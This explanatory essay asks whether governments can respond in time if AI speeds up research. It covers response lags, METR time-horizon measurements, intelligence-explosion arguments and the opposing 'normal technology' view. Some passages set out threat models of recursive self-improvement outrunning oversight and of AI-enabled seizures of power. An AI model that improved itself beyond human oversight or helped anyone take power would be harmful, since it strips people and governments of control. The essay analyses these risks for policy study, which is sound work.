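# Can governments keep up if AI speeds up research?

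## What it means for research to outpace government

Governments control new technology through laws, regulations, technical standards and emergency orders, most of which take months or years to prepare. AI systems now do part of the research behind new technology. They write software, search for security flaws, run experiments on other AI models and propose new materials and drug candidates. If this brings new capabilities to states, firms and criminals sooner, governments have less time to notice a problem, choose a measure and put it into force. There is disagreement about how much less time they would have and whether it matters.

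The dispute sharpened in the autumn of 2026. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) collected warnings from prominent people in AI safety, the field that tries to prevent severe harm from AI. Daniel Kokotajlo, who heads the forecasting group AI Futures Project, now expects an "intelligence explosion" in 2027, a very fast rise in capability as AI systems improve their successors. Paul Christiano, an OpenAI board member speaking for himself, saw a "reasonable chance" that within six months a disaster would kill very large numbers of people or someone would overthrow the government. Mother Jones calls a forecast that near an outlier. Most people who share the fear put such dangers a few years away. A November study by the research group METR set off much of the alarm, but the evidence does little to settle the matter because Anthropic, one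 of the frontier developers (the companies that train the most capable general-purpose models), redacted the study's most important data.

Six months, a year and "a few years" are very different spans for a legislature that needs two years to pass a law. So it helps to specify which one people mean by "fast".

### Three timelines

The research timeline runs from an idea to a working result, such as a program that finds a new class of software flaw in a laboratory test. The strategic timeline runs from that result to a change in what states, firms or attackers can do, for example when criminals start using the program against hospitals. The policy timeline runs from when the problem appears to when a government measure takes effect.

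AI can shorten the research timeline without shortening the strategic one, though people often conflate the two. If only the research timeline shortens, governments face more new results each year but get as much warning of each as they did before. They get less warning only if the strategic timeline shortens too, which depends on the technology. *The Biggest Risk of Embodied AI is Governance Lag* (Liu, 2026) discusses embodied AI, meaning robots and other machines that run on AI models. Deploying these machines takes capital, safety certification, on-site installation and changes to how work is organized, so they may spread much more slowly than the underlying models improve. But Liu expects that once firms have overcome those physical obstacles, improvements can arrive as software updates, faster than the regulators of any one sector can adjust. The strategic timeline may therefore be long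 for a warehouse's first robot but very short for each capability added later.

For safety purposes, research outpaces government when the policy timeline is longer than the strategic timeline. This depends largely on when the government starts work. A government that starts when a capability first appears in a laboratory may finish before anybody misuses the capability, but if it waits for the first harm, it can only limit further harm.

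### Where the delay comes from

The response lag is the time between the appearance of a capability or harm and the moment a government measure takes effect. It has three parts: the recognition lag, in which the government learns of the problem; the decision lag, in which it chooses a measure; and the implementation lag, in which it puts the measure into effect. These terms come from economists who study fiscal and monetary policy. They call the time before a measure is in place the inside lag, which includes all three parts, and the time the measure then needs to affect the economy the outside lag. The outside lag follows the response lag, so a rule can be in force for some time before it changes anyone's conduct.

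Outsiders most easily overlook the problem of recognition, or finding out what new AI models can do. METR, which publishes widely cited measurements of AI capability, says in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* that a single evaluation usually takes at least one to two weeks, that it can evaluate only some of the notable models, and that it releases a figure only once the model is public. After its May 2026 update, the page still had no figures for GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 or Grok 4.3. A government that relied on these figures would learn nothing about the models that companies use internally before release, or about several of those already on sale.

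Liu proposes a way to time such delays. An observational lag lasts until deployment and its effects become reliably visible, an institutional lag runs from a verified signal to a substantive response, and a distributive lag lasts until help reaches the workers or regions that need it. A response counts as substantive when it changes an enforceable obligation, opens a formal review, activates a funded programme or delivers material support. Public statements and preliminary consultations do not count. The response lag uses a stricter test, since a formal review binds nobody until it produces a measure. Liu also warns that an agency can react promptly to every case it sees and still be far behind if it misses most cases. Statistics on industrial robots, for instance, give the number of machines per 10,000 manufacturing workers but not which tasks those machines took over.

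Implementing a law can take a long time even after it passes. The European Union's AI Act has generally applied since August 2026, but its main duties for high-risk systems begin only in December 2027 and August 2028.

### The pacing problem and the Collingridge dilemma

Scholars of technology law called this mismatch the pacing problem well before current AI systems existed. Law and institutions tend to change more slowly than the technology they govern. Carvão, Adler and colleagues (2026), in *An Instrument to Evaluate Governance Proposals*, describe the problem as a structural inability of legal institutions to keep up, and cite work by Gary Marchant and others from 2011 and by Lyria Bennett Moses from 2007. The gap leaves some problems under rules that no longer fit them and others under no rules at all.

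Even if a legislature could act overnight, it would still face a problem that David Collingridge described in 1980. A technology is easy to control early on, when nobody knows its effects, but hard to control once the effects are clear, because by then it is deeply embedded. The internet is an example. As Carvão and colleagues recount, advocates of light regulation credit the American policies of the 1990s, which shielded the internet from regulation, with making modern electronic commerce possible. Their opponents blame two decades of weak rules on social media for harm to mental health and democracy. In the 1990s nobody could have known which of these effects to legislate for, and by the time people could argue about them, billions were using the services.

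The pacing problem is a reason for governments to act sooner, but the Collingridge dilemma is a reason to fear that acting early will mean acting wrongly. Carvão and colleagues note that detailed mandates on a young technology can lock early assumptions into law. If AI speeds up adoption as well as invention, it shortens the period when a technology's effects are visible and changing course is still easy. Deciding faster does not fully make up for that, because governments can learn some of the effects only by watching the technology in use.

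### How METR measures the pace of AI

Estimating how far AI advances during a response lag requires a measure of AI progress over calendar time. The best-known measure is METR's time horizon, which is the length of task an AI system can complete at a given success rate, usually 50%. Task length is the time a skilled human needs to do the task. METR pays professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity to do a set of tasks and records how long they take. It then has an AI system attempt the same tasks, fits a curve relating the system's chance of success to the human time, and finds the task length at which that chance is 50%.

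A two-hour horizon refers to how long a task takes a person, not how long the system works unattended; the system usually finishes much faster. Its chance of success also varies between two-hour tasks, rather than being 50% on each. METR gives the example of GPT-5, which has a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, it always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest. The human times are for somebody new to the project, such as a freelance contractor, who needs longer than a colleague who knows the code.

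The horizon has grown exponentially, so the key figure is its doubling time. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), the March paper in which METR introduced the measure, found that the horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019 and added that growth might have sped up since 2024. By November 2026 the usual figure was four months, as given in Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), a summary of reporting by MIT Technology Review.

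The set of tasks behind these figures has become too easy for the best models. The version that METR (2026) released in January has 228 tasks, of which only 31 take a person eight hours or more. When a model succeeds at nearly all of them, the curve crosses 50% at lengths where there are few tasks or none, so the result depends on a handful of tasks and on guesses about how long people would need. In March, METR (2026) estimated that correcting for uncertain human times might lower the leading models' horizons by about 30%, though it could not rule out anything from no reduction to 60%. On 8 May, when METR added an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview to the chart, it also added a notice that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) published an update on 20 November, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, whose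 full title adds that these capabilities "are getting harder to measure". According to Newsroom America, the update adds much longer and more open-ended tasks, and the models do worse on those that call for judgment than on coding.

The doubling time has held up better than the horizons. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026), a pseudonymous reanalysis, carried the uncertainty about how long tasks take humans through the whole calculation. A systematic error in those times could shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, but the doubling time moved by less than 10% in every variant. An error that multiplies every horizon by the same amount does not change the growth rate. METR may have given the harder tasks to more skilled people, a bias that the reanalysis could not test and that might still change the doubling time.

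### Growth during the lag

Suppose a quantity doubles every T months and a government needs L months to respond. During that lag, the quantity doubles L/T times, so it grows by a factor of 2^(L/T). If the lag is 24 months and the doubling time is seven months, the quantity doubles 3.4 times and grows about 11-fold. If the doubling time is four months, it doubles six times and grows 64-fold.

| Response lag | Growth if T = 7 months | Growth if T = 4 months |
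|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 1.8-fold | 2.8-fold |
| 14 months | 4-fold | 11-fold |
| 24 months | 11-fold | 64-fold |
| 36 months | 35-fold | 512-fold |

Under the faster trend, a government would have to cut its lag from 24 months to about 14 (24 × 4/7 = 13.7) to face only the 11-fold growth of the slower trend. Small errors in the doubling time, T, matter because T is in the exponent. Raising the four-month figure by 10% reduces the 64-fold growth to 44-fold, while lowering it by 10% increases the growth to 102-fold.

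The compression factor expresses the same thing without relying on any one benchmark. It is the number of years of progress at the earlier rate that now happen in one year. If the doubling time falls from seven months to four, the factor is 7/4, or 1.75, and the government's lag must shrink by the same factor to keep it from falling further behind. *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, in The Indian Express, reports that METR estimates a factor of 1.9 for Anthropic's models since October 2025, using a different index. At a factor of 2, a two-year procedure spans four years of progress at the old rate, and a bill that would have been two years behind when it passed would now be four years behind.

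That calculation assumes a constant compression factor, but the most alarmed forecasters expect it to rise. If it rose evenly from 2 to 4 over a two-year procedure, the procedure would span six years of progress at the old rate instead of four. These forecasters expect the rise because of recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems develop better AI systems, which then do the same faster. The Indian Express defines the term strictly, as a system designing and building its own successor with no human involvement. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* uses it more broadly, for any process by which AI speeds up the development of future AI. Recursive self-improvement is already under way in this broader sense but not in the strict one, since OpenAI describes humans as still central to the work.

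A time horizon 64 times longer does not make a model 64 times as dangerous, because harm tends to come at thresholds. If a model can carry out some attack once its horizon passes eight hours, the doubling from four hours to eight matters enormously and the next three doublings may add little. The scale is also an uneven measure of difficulty. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) reanalysed the results of 26 AI systems and found that tasks hardly get harder for AI between two and 30 minutes of human time. Going from three minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, though both are tenfold increases. The figures also come mainly from software work. In January, METR (2026) estimated that horizons were 40 to 100 times shorter for tasks that involve looking at and operating a computer screen, and that Claude 4.5 Sonnet's horizon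 for making coffee in the real world was about two minutes. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Ramez Naam argues that the benchmark is misleading even for software. Using data that OpenAI and Google have released on their internal work, he calculates that AI reaches 80% success only on tasks of about 16 minutes at OpenAI and nine minutes at Google, whereas extrapolating from the benchmark implies many hours.

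The formula also leaves out the law. A duty to report serious incidents or pay for damage applies equally to a model with a two-hour horizon and one with a two-hundred-hour horizon, so a government does not have to rewrite it at each doubling. A rule that names a fixed technical threshold, however, can become outdated within a year. The lag causes harm when a new problem falls outside every existing rule, and much of the disagreement is about how often that will happen.

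Some people think governments will be outrun because strategically important changes will soon come faster than any legislature or agency can respond. Others expect bottlenecks, the steps in research and deployment that AI does not speed up, to keep change gradual enough for ordinary procedures. They point to trials, construction and the slow adoption of new tools. A third group thinks governments can respond in time without matching the pace of research, by establishing general duties and standing powers before they know exactly which developments will require them.

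## The case that government will be outrun

MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025), in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, make the fullest argument that research will outrun governments. They claim that people would struggle to make good decisions at such a speed and could not easily reverse some of the bad ones. They do not say that fast progress is worse than slow progress.

MacAskill and Moorhouse start with AI systems that can do almost all the thinking involved in research. The amount of research these systems do would grow far faster than the number of human researchers ever has, and a century of technological progress at the past rate would take ten years. Human thinking and institutional schedules would not speed up to match. Meanwhile, new weapons, automated armies and other inventions would force decisions with lasting effects. They call such developments "grand challenges".

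### A century in a decade

MacAskill and Moorhouse measure AI research effort by the number of remote human researchers who would contribute as much. To estimate its growth, they start from the falling cost of running a model of a given ability. GPT-3.5 cost $20 per million tokens (fragments of words) in late 2022. By early 2025, a model that scored higher on a broad exam-style benchmark cost about $0.04, a 500-fold drop in under three years, or roughly tenfold a year. The computing capacity available for running models also grows about 2.5-fold a year. Together, these trends mean that each year developers could run about 25 times as many AI researchers of the same ability, which is growth of 2,400%. Human research effort grows about 4% a year, so MacAskill and Moorhouse say that AI research effort grows at least 600 times faster.

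These rates matter little until parity, the point at which AI systems contribute as much to research as all human researchers together. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* treats parity as likely within two decades and possible well within one.

To get from research effort to technology, MacAskill and Moorhouse use a standard model from growth economics with two kinds of diminishing returns. Easy discoveries run out, and researchers who work in parallel get in each other's way. In this model, a century of progress in a decade requires research effort to grow about 600-fold over the decade, or nearly double every year. Their conservative scenario assumes that training runs stop growing at parity and that AI does not speed up its own improvement. Effort still grows fivefold a year, or ten-million-fold over the decade. They then raise the requirement to 10,000-fold to allow for slow experiments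 and scarce equipment, and the conservative scenario still exceeds it a thousand times over. (Elsewhere they put the low case at ten-billion-fold, which does not match their own table, but the argument needs only the smaller number.)

### Asymmetric acceleration

To illustrate such a speedup, MacAskill and Moorhouse imagine all the discoveries and inventions of 1925 to 2025 arriving in the decade after 1925. Physicists discover nuclear fission in mid-1926 and test an atomic bomb about 200 days later. The Cuban missile crisis lasts 31 hours instead of 13 days. President Kennedy has 20 minutes to decide how to answer Khrushchev's ultimatum. Vasili Arkhipov, a Soviet submarine officer, has less than an hour to talk his captain out of launching a nuclear torpedo. Robert Kennedy, who took part in the actual negotiations, later wrote that if they had had only 24 hours to decide, they would have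 taken a quite different course with "far more risks".

If everything sped up tenfold, including thought, the same history would happen sooner. The danger comes from what MacAskill and Moorhouse call asymmetric acceleration, in which technology speeds up but people and institutions speed up much less or not at all. This has the same effect as slowing people down, so in a second version of their thought experiment, technology advances at its real historical pace but everyone is awake for only an hour and 40 minutes a day. Fixed schedules also slow institutions. The US Food and Drug Administration, for instance, must announce advisory meetings at least 15 days ahead, which may have delayed a Covid-19 vaccine.

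The asymmetry would also exist inside the companies that build AI. Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, notes that AI may speed up the development of AI capabilities more than safety research, deliberation at the company, or society's ability to respond. If so, a government that counted on a developer's managers to notice trouble first would be relying on people who had also fallen behind.

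### Why later AI advice may come too late

MacAskill and Moorhouse think some problems can be left to future AI, since systems able to do a century of research could also tell governments how to respond to it. They see little point in spending heavily on a manual search for drug candidates now if AI will soon do it far better, and they would leave most work on nanotechnology until later. But they think other problems cannot wait for superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any human.

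Some dangers may arrive before AI can give governments useful advice. A politician or company head might use AI of middling ability to seize power, and would then control the better systems that came later. Automated armies would make this harder to undo, since a dictator with one would no longer depend on human supporters who might desert.

Other solutions are available only for a while. Treaties take years to negotiate, and because officials serve fixed terms, the people in charge during the period of fast progress may have taken office before it began. Some bargains also have to be made before anyone knows who will win. The United States and China might both prefer a guaranteed 20% of the power and resources that superintelligence brings to a 20% chance of getting all of them, but once one country has won, it has no reason to share.

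Governments may also fail to use good advice when they have it. Procurement and confidentiality rules keep civil servants in sensitive posts from using the best models, and politicians already choose many advisers for their loyalty. This is the weakest of the reasons, because a government can change its procurement rules in advance. Early seizures of power are a more serious problem, and would remain one even if progress were much slower than MacAskill and Moorhouse expect.

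### Which premises carry the weight

The growth figures are rough empirical estimates. For example, training computation has grown about 4.5-fold a year since 2010, but the 90% confidence interval for 2022 to 2024 runs from 1.5-fold to 11.8-fold. The conclusion does not depend heavily on precise figures, however. If AI research effort grew only 2.5-fold a year after parity, a tenth of the headline rate, it would still grow about 9,500-fold in a decade and nearly meet the stricter requirement.

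Parity is the more doubtful premise. We can infer little about the price of a research result from the price of a correct exam answer. MacAskill and Moorhouse acknowledge that benchmarks consist of self-contained tasks with quick feedback, whereas researchers have to choose their questions and wait days for experiments. Their argument that enormous growth in AI effort will bring enormous progress works only if AI takes over whole research jobs, leaving almost nothing for people to do. Suppose AI does its share of a project instantly and people do the rest at their old speed. AI then has to do half the work to double the project's speed, and two-thirds to triple it. If it does 90%, the project goes ten times faster, and adding more AI researchers won't speed it up any further.

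Physical experiments raise a similar problem. MacAskill and Moorhouse reply that slow fields would not hold down the average, because mathematics, computer science and simulation-heavy biology could advance much faster. But this reply weakens the thought experiment, because the inventions that made the last century so hard to govern were largely physical, such as the atomic bomb. A decade with several centuries' worth of mathematics and the usual progress in weapons might count as "a century in a decade" without producing anything like the missile crisis. MacAskill and Moorhouse also expect better-designed experiments and eventually robots to speed up physical research, but they have much less evidence for that.

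The claim about irreversible decisions is a political judgment that no trend in computing can confirm. It depends less on speed than the other premises, because a permanent seizure of power would be just as permanent if technology were moving slowly.

### If research speeds up by a factor of 2 or 3

A compression factor of 10 is far above anything anyone has measured. METR's estimate for Anthropic's models was 1.9, and that concerned progress in AI itself rather than technology in general. The same arithmetic gives these results for smaller factors:

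| Compression factor | Length of the missile crisis | Equivalent waking time per day | Progress during a three-year legislative process | Time for a century of progress |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 6.5 days | 8 h 20 min | 6 years | 50 years |
| 3 | 4.3 days | 5 h 33 min | 9 years | 33 years |
| 10 | 31 hours | 1 h 40 min | 30 years | 10 years |

If events moved two or three times faster, leaders could still make crisis decisions fairly well. The Cuban missile crisis would shrink to Robert Kennedy's 24 hours only if events moved 13 times faster. Lawmaking would suffer more because it is already slow. A twofold or threefold speedup therefore still supports the claim that ordinary legislation will fall behind, but not the claim that leaders will have no time to think. It would also leave time for several elections and considerable trial and error, which MacAskill and Moorhouse expect a tenfold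 acceleration to rule out.

Several other publications make this more modest case. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), written with guidance from more than 100 experts, points out that AI capabilities can change from month to month while laws take years. Its "evidence dilemma", between acting too early and waiting too long for data, is close to Collingridge's. The report does not predict that governments will fall behind. It says progress up to 2030 could plausibly slow down, continue at its present rate or accelerate dramatically.

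International agreements lag even further behind. *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance* (2026) contrasts negotiations that take years with AI systems that developers update monthly or even weekly. This contrast somewhat exaggerates the problem, since most updates create no danger that would require a new treaty.

The Centre for Future Generations, a think tank, goes further in *The closing window for AI governance*. It notes that the EU's AI Act took over three years to pass and will be hard to amend, and warns that if AI speeds up its own development, rules could become obsolete within months of taking effect. Yet it also fears that the Act came too early and may lock the EU into the wrong approach, which is the Collingridge dilemma again. Its expectation of rapid change comes partly from ten scenarios it wrote itself, which can show where a government is unprepared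 but are poor evidence of how fast change will come.

### The feedback loop in AI research

*What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) gives the best reason to expect a factor well above 3, at least for AI itself. GovAI, a research centre on AI governance, lists the paper under 28 September 2026. Its authors include Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two pioneers of the field, as well as OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki and Anthropic's co-founder Jack Clark. The company researchers signed in a personal capacity, according to InfoCom's *Ερευνητές ζητούν κρατικό έλεγχο πριν από μια πιθανή «έκρηξη νοημοσύνης»* (2026).

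Chan and colleagues focus on software because it allows the fastest loop of recursive self-improvement. Developers can use improved systems for the next round of research almost immediately, while new hardware requires years of manufacturing and construction. Once AI does all AI research, better software has the same effect as a larger research workforce. Whether progress then accelerates depends on the returns to research effort, *r*, which is roughly the number of times software efficiency doubles each time research effort doubles. If *r* is below 1, discoveries get harder faster than the workforce grows, and progress fades. If *r* is exactly 1, progress continues at a steady rate, and if it is above 1, progress accelerates.

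Ho and Whitfill used historical data from three subfields of AI research to estimate *r*, and their central estimates fell between 1.2 and 1.9. Chan and colleagues calculate that if *r* stayed in that range and nothing else slowed research, AI progress would be ten times faster within about a year and a half of full automation. A year's worth of today's progress would then take about five weeks, and even a one-week METR evaluation would span about ten weeks' worth.

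Chan and colleagues acknowledge that those conditions are demanding and call the evidence preliminary and in places indirect. The limited data suggest that software alone could not drive an explosion if the computing power needed for research experiments grows in proportion to the largest training runs, and nobody knows whether it does. Training runs can also take three months or more. Productivity gains from automation have not yet reached the level needed to set off an explosion, though Chan and colleagues think newer systems are probably getting close. MacAskill and Moorhouse had earlier estimated a roughly even chance that such a loop would accelerate progress.

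Chan and colleagues also describe how AI could speed up threats more than defences in some fields. In cybersecurity, attackers and defenders could both move at the speed of AI. In biology, AI might speed up the design of both viruses and vaccines, but a virus spreads by itself, while people have to manufacture, distribute and administer a vaccine. A government could therefore keep up in one field and fall badly behind in another, even if research sped up equally in both.

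They conclude that an intelligence explosion would outpace normal policymaking, so governments must prepare plans beforehand and activate them as evidence appears. They do not claim that governments are bound to fail, and they list reasons why there might be more time: AI could become superhuman in a few fields long before it does in general, and experiments and supply chains could slow technology even after AI had advanced rapidly.

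### What European experts expect

Many specialists in AI policy share the basic expectation. *Governing rapid technological change* (Ojanen, Anttila and colleagues, 2025) reports a Policy Delphi, a multi-round survey that aims to map disagreements among experts rather than bring them to a consensus. In April 2024 the researchers invited 203 experts on European AI policy, and 29 took part, 22 in the first round and 19 in the second, with 12 answering both. The first round had eight academics, seven people from think tanks and other non-governmental organisations, five policymakers and two people from industry.

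Survey respondents rated the prediction that AI development over the next ten years "will be too fast for governments to keep up", resulting in regulatory gaps. Of them, 36% called this very likely, 45% called it likely, 18% were neutral, and nobody called it unlikely. Most (86%) also called this outcome undesirable or very undesirable.

The 81% who expected governments to fall behind were 18 people. Only about one in nine of those invited answered the first round, and people who worry about regulation may have been more willing to reply. The researchers did not repeat the item in the second round, so the figure comes from a single poll. It also dates from mid-2024, before the advances that now worry people most. The statement they agreed with concerned only regulatory gaps, a much milder problem than the loss of control that MacAskill and Moorhouse fear.

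The written comments show more disagreement than the percentages do. One respondent wrote that democracies decide slowly because they have to consult all groups in society, and suggested more agile procedures that keep those safeguards. Another called the idea that regulation lags behind innovation an old argument that is "not universally true", and pointed out that neither the AI Act nor the GDPR, the EU's data protection law, is tied to a particular technology. This respondent argued that regulation sets out the values that new technologies have to conform to.

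## The case that bottlenecks will keep the change slow enough

If a new capability takes decades to change how people live and work, a legislature that needs three years to pass a law has time to spare. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton University, expect AI to spread at roughly that pace. Their paper *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025) compares AI to electricity and the internet. By "normal" they mean that people and institutions control how a technology gets used and change slowly however good it becomes, not that the technology is minor.

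Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI's effects to be slow even if capabilities keep advancing rapidly, so they found it strange that their essay won new readers in 2025 after OpenAI's GPT-5 disappointed many people (*A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, 2025). Their view is not supported by a weak model or contradicted by a breakthrough.

### Invention, application and diffusion

Narayanan and Kapoor distinguish between invention, innovation and diffusion, which people often treat as one step. Invention produces new AI methods, such as large language models. Innovation turns those methods into products and applications. Diffusion is the wider social process by which use of the products spreads, and it can require new habits, laws and ways of organizing work. In slides for a talk on the essay, Narayanan uses programming as an example. Language models are the invention, an AI code editor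 is a product, and individuals who make simple apps with AI are early adopters.

On this account, most of AI's benefits and harms come when it is used, so the research timeline could shrink a great deal while the strategic timeline stayed long. Electrification is the main precedent. For nearly 40 years after Edison opened his first central generating station, electric power barely showed up in productivity statistics. Factory owners who switched to electricity gained little until they redesigned whole factories around production lines, which also meant giving workers more autonomy and hiring and training them differently.

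Narayanan and Kapoor see the same gap between access and use today. In August 2024, 40% of American adults used generative AI, but it accounted for only 0.5% to 3.5% of work hours. Almost a year after OpenAI added "thinking" models to ChatGPT, fewer than 1% of users chose them on any given day. Counts of users can therefore be very misleading, though these figures are too old to show how much people use AI now. The journalist Derek Thompson thinks AI is far more dangerous than Narayanan and Kapoor do, but in 2026 he agreed with them about jobs. He noted that economic growth was average, American unemployment was below 5%, and employment was rising even in occupations that had seemed easy to automate.

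### Where mistakes are costly

AI spreads most slowly where its failures would hurt people. Narayanan and Kapoor had earlier reviewed about 50 kinds of software that predict people's behaviour to make decisions about them, such as which defendants will reoffend or which children are at risk of abuse. Most of it still relied on simple, decades-old statistical methods. Narayanan and Kapoor think safety is a major reason, because it is hard to foresee how a complex model will behave in every condition it will meet. The health-software company Epic, for example, sold hospitals a tool for predicting sepsis that had looked accurate in the company's own tests but missed two-thirds of cases in hospitals. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, which doctors do once they suspect sepsis.

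Safety also slows development itself. AlphaZero, a game-playing program, became better at chess than any human after playing against itself for three hours, according to *Lab vs. Life*, an essay on Narayanan and Kapoor's argument. Work on Waymo's self-driving cars goes back 20 years. The cars also improve through repeated trials, but these take place on real roads, and the company can't run a thousand times as many without endangering people.

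Law enforces some of these limits. The US Food and Drug Administration supervises medical devices, and the EU's AI Act sets strict requirements for high-risk systems. So part of the delay that gives governments time comes from rules they have already made. Where no rule exists, Narayanan and Kapoor expect governments to add one, as American regulators did after the Flash Crash of 2010, a sudden market collapse in which automated trading probably played a part. The new curbs included circuit breakers, which halt trading when prices fall too fast. But regulators added them after the crash, so the example shows that governments can learn from a survivable accident, not that they can act before one happens.

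### The bottleneck formula

AI that does its share of a project instantly is the extreme case. A general formula also covers AI that is merely faster. Suppose a project takes one year and AI speeds up a share *p* of the work by a factor of *s*. The rest of the work still takes 1 − *p* of a year, while the accelerated part takes *p*/*s*. The new duration is the sum of the two, so the project as a whole speeds up by

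1 / ((1 − *p*) + *p*/*s*)

Computer scientists use Amdahl's law to calculate how much faster a program runs when only part of it speeds up. By the same calculation, if AI does the work that takes up 90% of a project's time ten times faster, the project takes 0.1 + 0.09 = 0.19 of its original time, which makes it about 5.3 times faster.

A drug programme that lasts 12 years, four of them in the laboratory, would still take eight years if AI removed the laboratory work entirely. Those eight years would mostly go to trials and approval, and the programme would be only 1.5 times as fast. If AI made the laboratory work ten times faster instead, the programme would take 8.4 years, and any further improvement in laboratory AI could save less than five months.

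| Share of the work that AI speeds up | AI is 10 times faster | AI is 100 times faster | AI is instant |
|---|---|---|---|
| One-third | 1.4 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| Half | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2 |
| 90% | 5.3 | 9.2 | 10 |
| 99% | 9.2 | 50 | 100 |

The formula gives the duration of one project, but the number of projects could also grow. A drug company that no longer needed four years of laboratory work for each candidate could start many more programmes at once. Regulators would have almost as much warning of each drug as before but many more drugs to assess, so an agency with the same staff could still fall behind.

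The formula also treats the shares as fixed, although people reorganize their work around whatever is slow. If they found a way for AI to do 99% of a project rather than 90%, the maximum speedup would rise from ten times to 100 times. Electrification supports both sides, because reorganizing factories released the gains but took decades. Narayanan and Kapoor's view can withstand this objection as long as reorganization remains slow. It would be harder to defend if new firms, with no existing work to reorganize, were built around AI from the start and took over their industries within a few years.

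AI might also shorten the slow steps. If it removed the laboratory work and halved the remaining eight years of the drug programme, the programme would run 3 times as fast, instead of 1.5 times. Narayanan and Kapoor reply that many limits lie outside AI systems, so an AI system cannot overcome them by improving its own design. Air traffic control still runs on technology from the middle of the twentieth century, though everyone can see the problems this causes. Much of what organizations know is unwritten, and some knowledge requires experiments on people, which societies will not let anyone scale up quickly.

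This is a good answer for limits that come from nature or from institutions that are slow to change, but a weaker one for limits that governments impose, because governments can lift them. If patients demanded faster approvals, or a rival country offered them, a government might drop the requirements that were giving it time. The view would then still hold as advice to keep certain bottlenecks in place, but not as a prediction that they will last.

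### When one user is enough

Average rates of adoption are a poor guide to harms that one person can cause. A hospital has to retrain its staff, protect its patients and satisfy regulators before it relies on a new model, but a criminal who uses one to attack the hospital has to do none of this.

In *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* (2026), their answer to Thompson, Narayanan and Kapoor accept that an attacker can cause harm without going through the slow process of organizational adoption. They base their case about misuse instead on the balance between attack and defence, and on what they call resilience, a system's capacity to withstand and adapt to harm.

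Narayanan and Kapoor prefer resilience to what they call extraordinary intervention. An intervention is more extraordinary the more it restricts activity before anyone has demonstrated harm, burdens people not directly responsible for the harm, or bypasses normal democratic procedure. A government that banned the release of a model by emergency order would do all three. They do not rule out every such measure, but they think controls on the spread of AI would be harsh and ineffective. Controls on nuclear weapons worked to some extent because a bomb requires enriched uranium, which is hard to get. AI has no equivalent, and they estimate that openly available models trail the best ones by a few months at most. To preserve even that gap, a government would have to license models and restrict what researchers may publish.

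Narayanan and Kapoor use cybersecurity as their model for an alternative to restricting access to AI. When worms began to spread across the internet, software companies improved their browsers and operating systems, repaired flaws faster and paid outsiders to report them. Governments did not restrict access to computers. Tools that find flaws at a scale no human can match have been free for years, and defenders have benefited from them because they have deeper access to their own systems than attackers do. Narayanan and Kapoor want similar efforts for AI to reach schools, hospitals, power grids and small government agencies. They also propose screening orders for synthetic biological material and tracking access to dangerous materials, which would help prevent biological attacks whether or not the attacker used AI.

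They admit that the earlier transition was painful, with 15-year-olds taking down leading e-commerce sites. They also admit that resilience depends on competent ordinary policymaking, which the US government is bad at. By May 2026, they had seen no concrete federal action even on measures that both camps support, such as transparency and auditing.

Defences also take time to spread. A hospital that takes years to adopt useful AI may take just as long to adopt AI-assisted security, so slow adoption, which is reassuring for jobs, becomes a danger. If dangerous capabilities become widely available within months, governments have only those months to prepare. Narayanan and Kapoor may be right that resilience is the better policy, but they have given no reason to expect that there will be enough time to build it against misuse.

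### Research inside AI companies

If bottlenecks slow the feedback loop in AI research, slow public adoption won't be one of them, because a frontier developer can use a new model in its own research before any customers have it.

Ramez Naam, a technology writer who expects very rapid progress in AI, thinks the feedback loop in which AI improvements lead to further improvements is too weak to sustain itself. In *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?* (2026), he estimates that the loop would have to be roughly five to ten times stronger than current data suggest. On the simplest reading, a loop sustains itself when each gain produces another at least as large, so today's loop would return only 10% to 20% of each gain. An initial gain of 100 would lead to another 10 to 20, then 1 to 4, and so on, for a total of about 111 to 125.

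Noah Smith, who published Naam's article on his economics blog, summarizes the reasoning in *Does it really matter if there's an intelligence explosion?* (2026). In OpenAI's data, AI automates only short stretches of research. Each increase in capability speeds up research less than the one before, and further progress takes exponentially more money and computing power. Naam also saw no sign in September that AI progress was accelerating.

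METR estimated in November that Anthropic's progress was about twice as fast as before, which weakens that last point but does not refute the others. The economists Luis Garicano and Alex Imas, whom Smith also cites, accept that progress has accelerated but find that each step costs more than the last. In *Iron Makes Iron* (2026), Dean Ball of OpenAI, writing in a personal capacity, reports a similar objection to METR's study, which is that Anthropic's spending on computing power seems to be growing even faster than its models' capabilities.

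The larger uncertainty is whether Naam's estimate would hold once AI did all the research. *Will AI R&D Automation cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (Eth and Davidson, 2025) concludes that feedback could then overcome diminishing returns, and Chan and colleagues' range for *r*, from 1.2 to 1.9, supports this. Naam means his argument to cover fully autonomous research, but his data come from systems that still leave much of the work to people. By the bottleneck formula, automating the last 10% of the work would speed up research more than automating the first 90%. Naam acknowledges that forecasters have repeatedly underestimated AI and that he could be doing the same. Even if he is right that there will be no explosion, research could still speed up too much for a legislature to keep pace.

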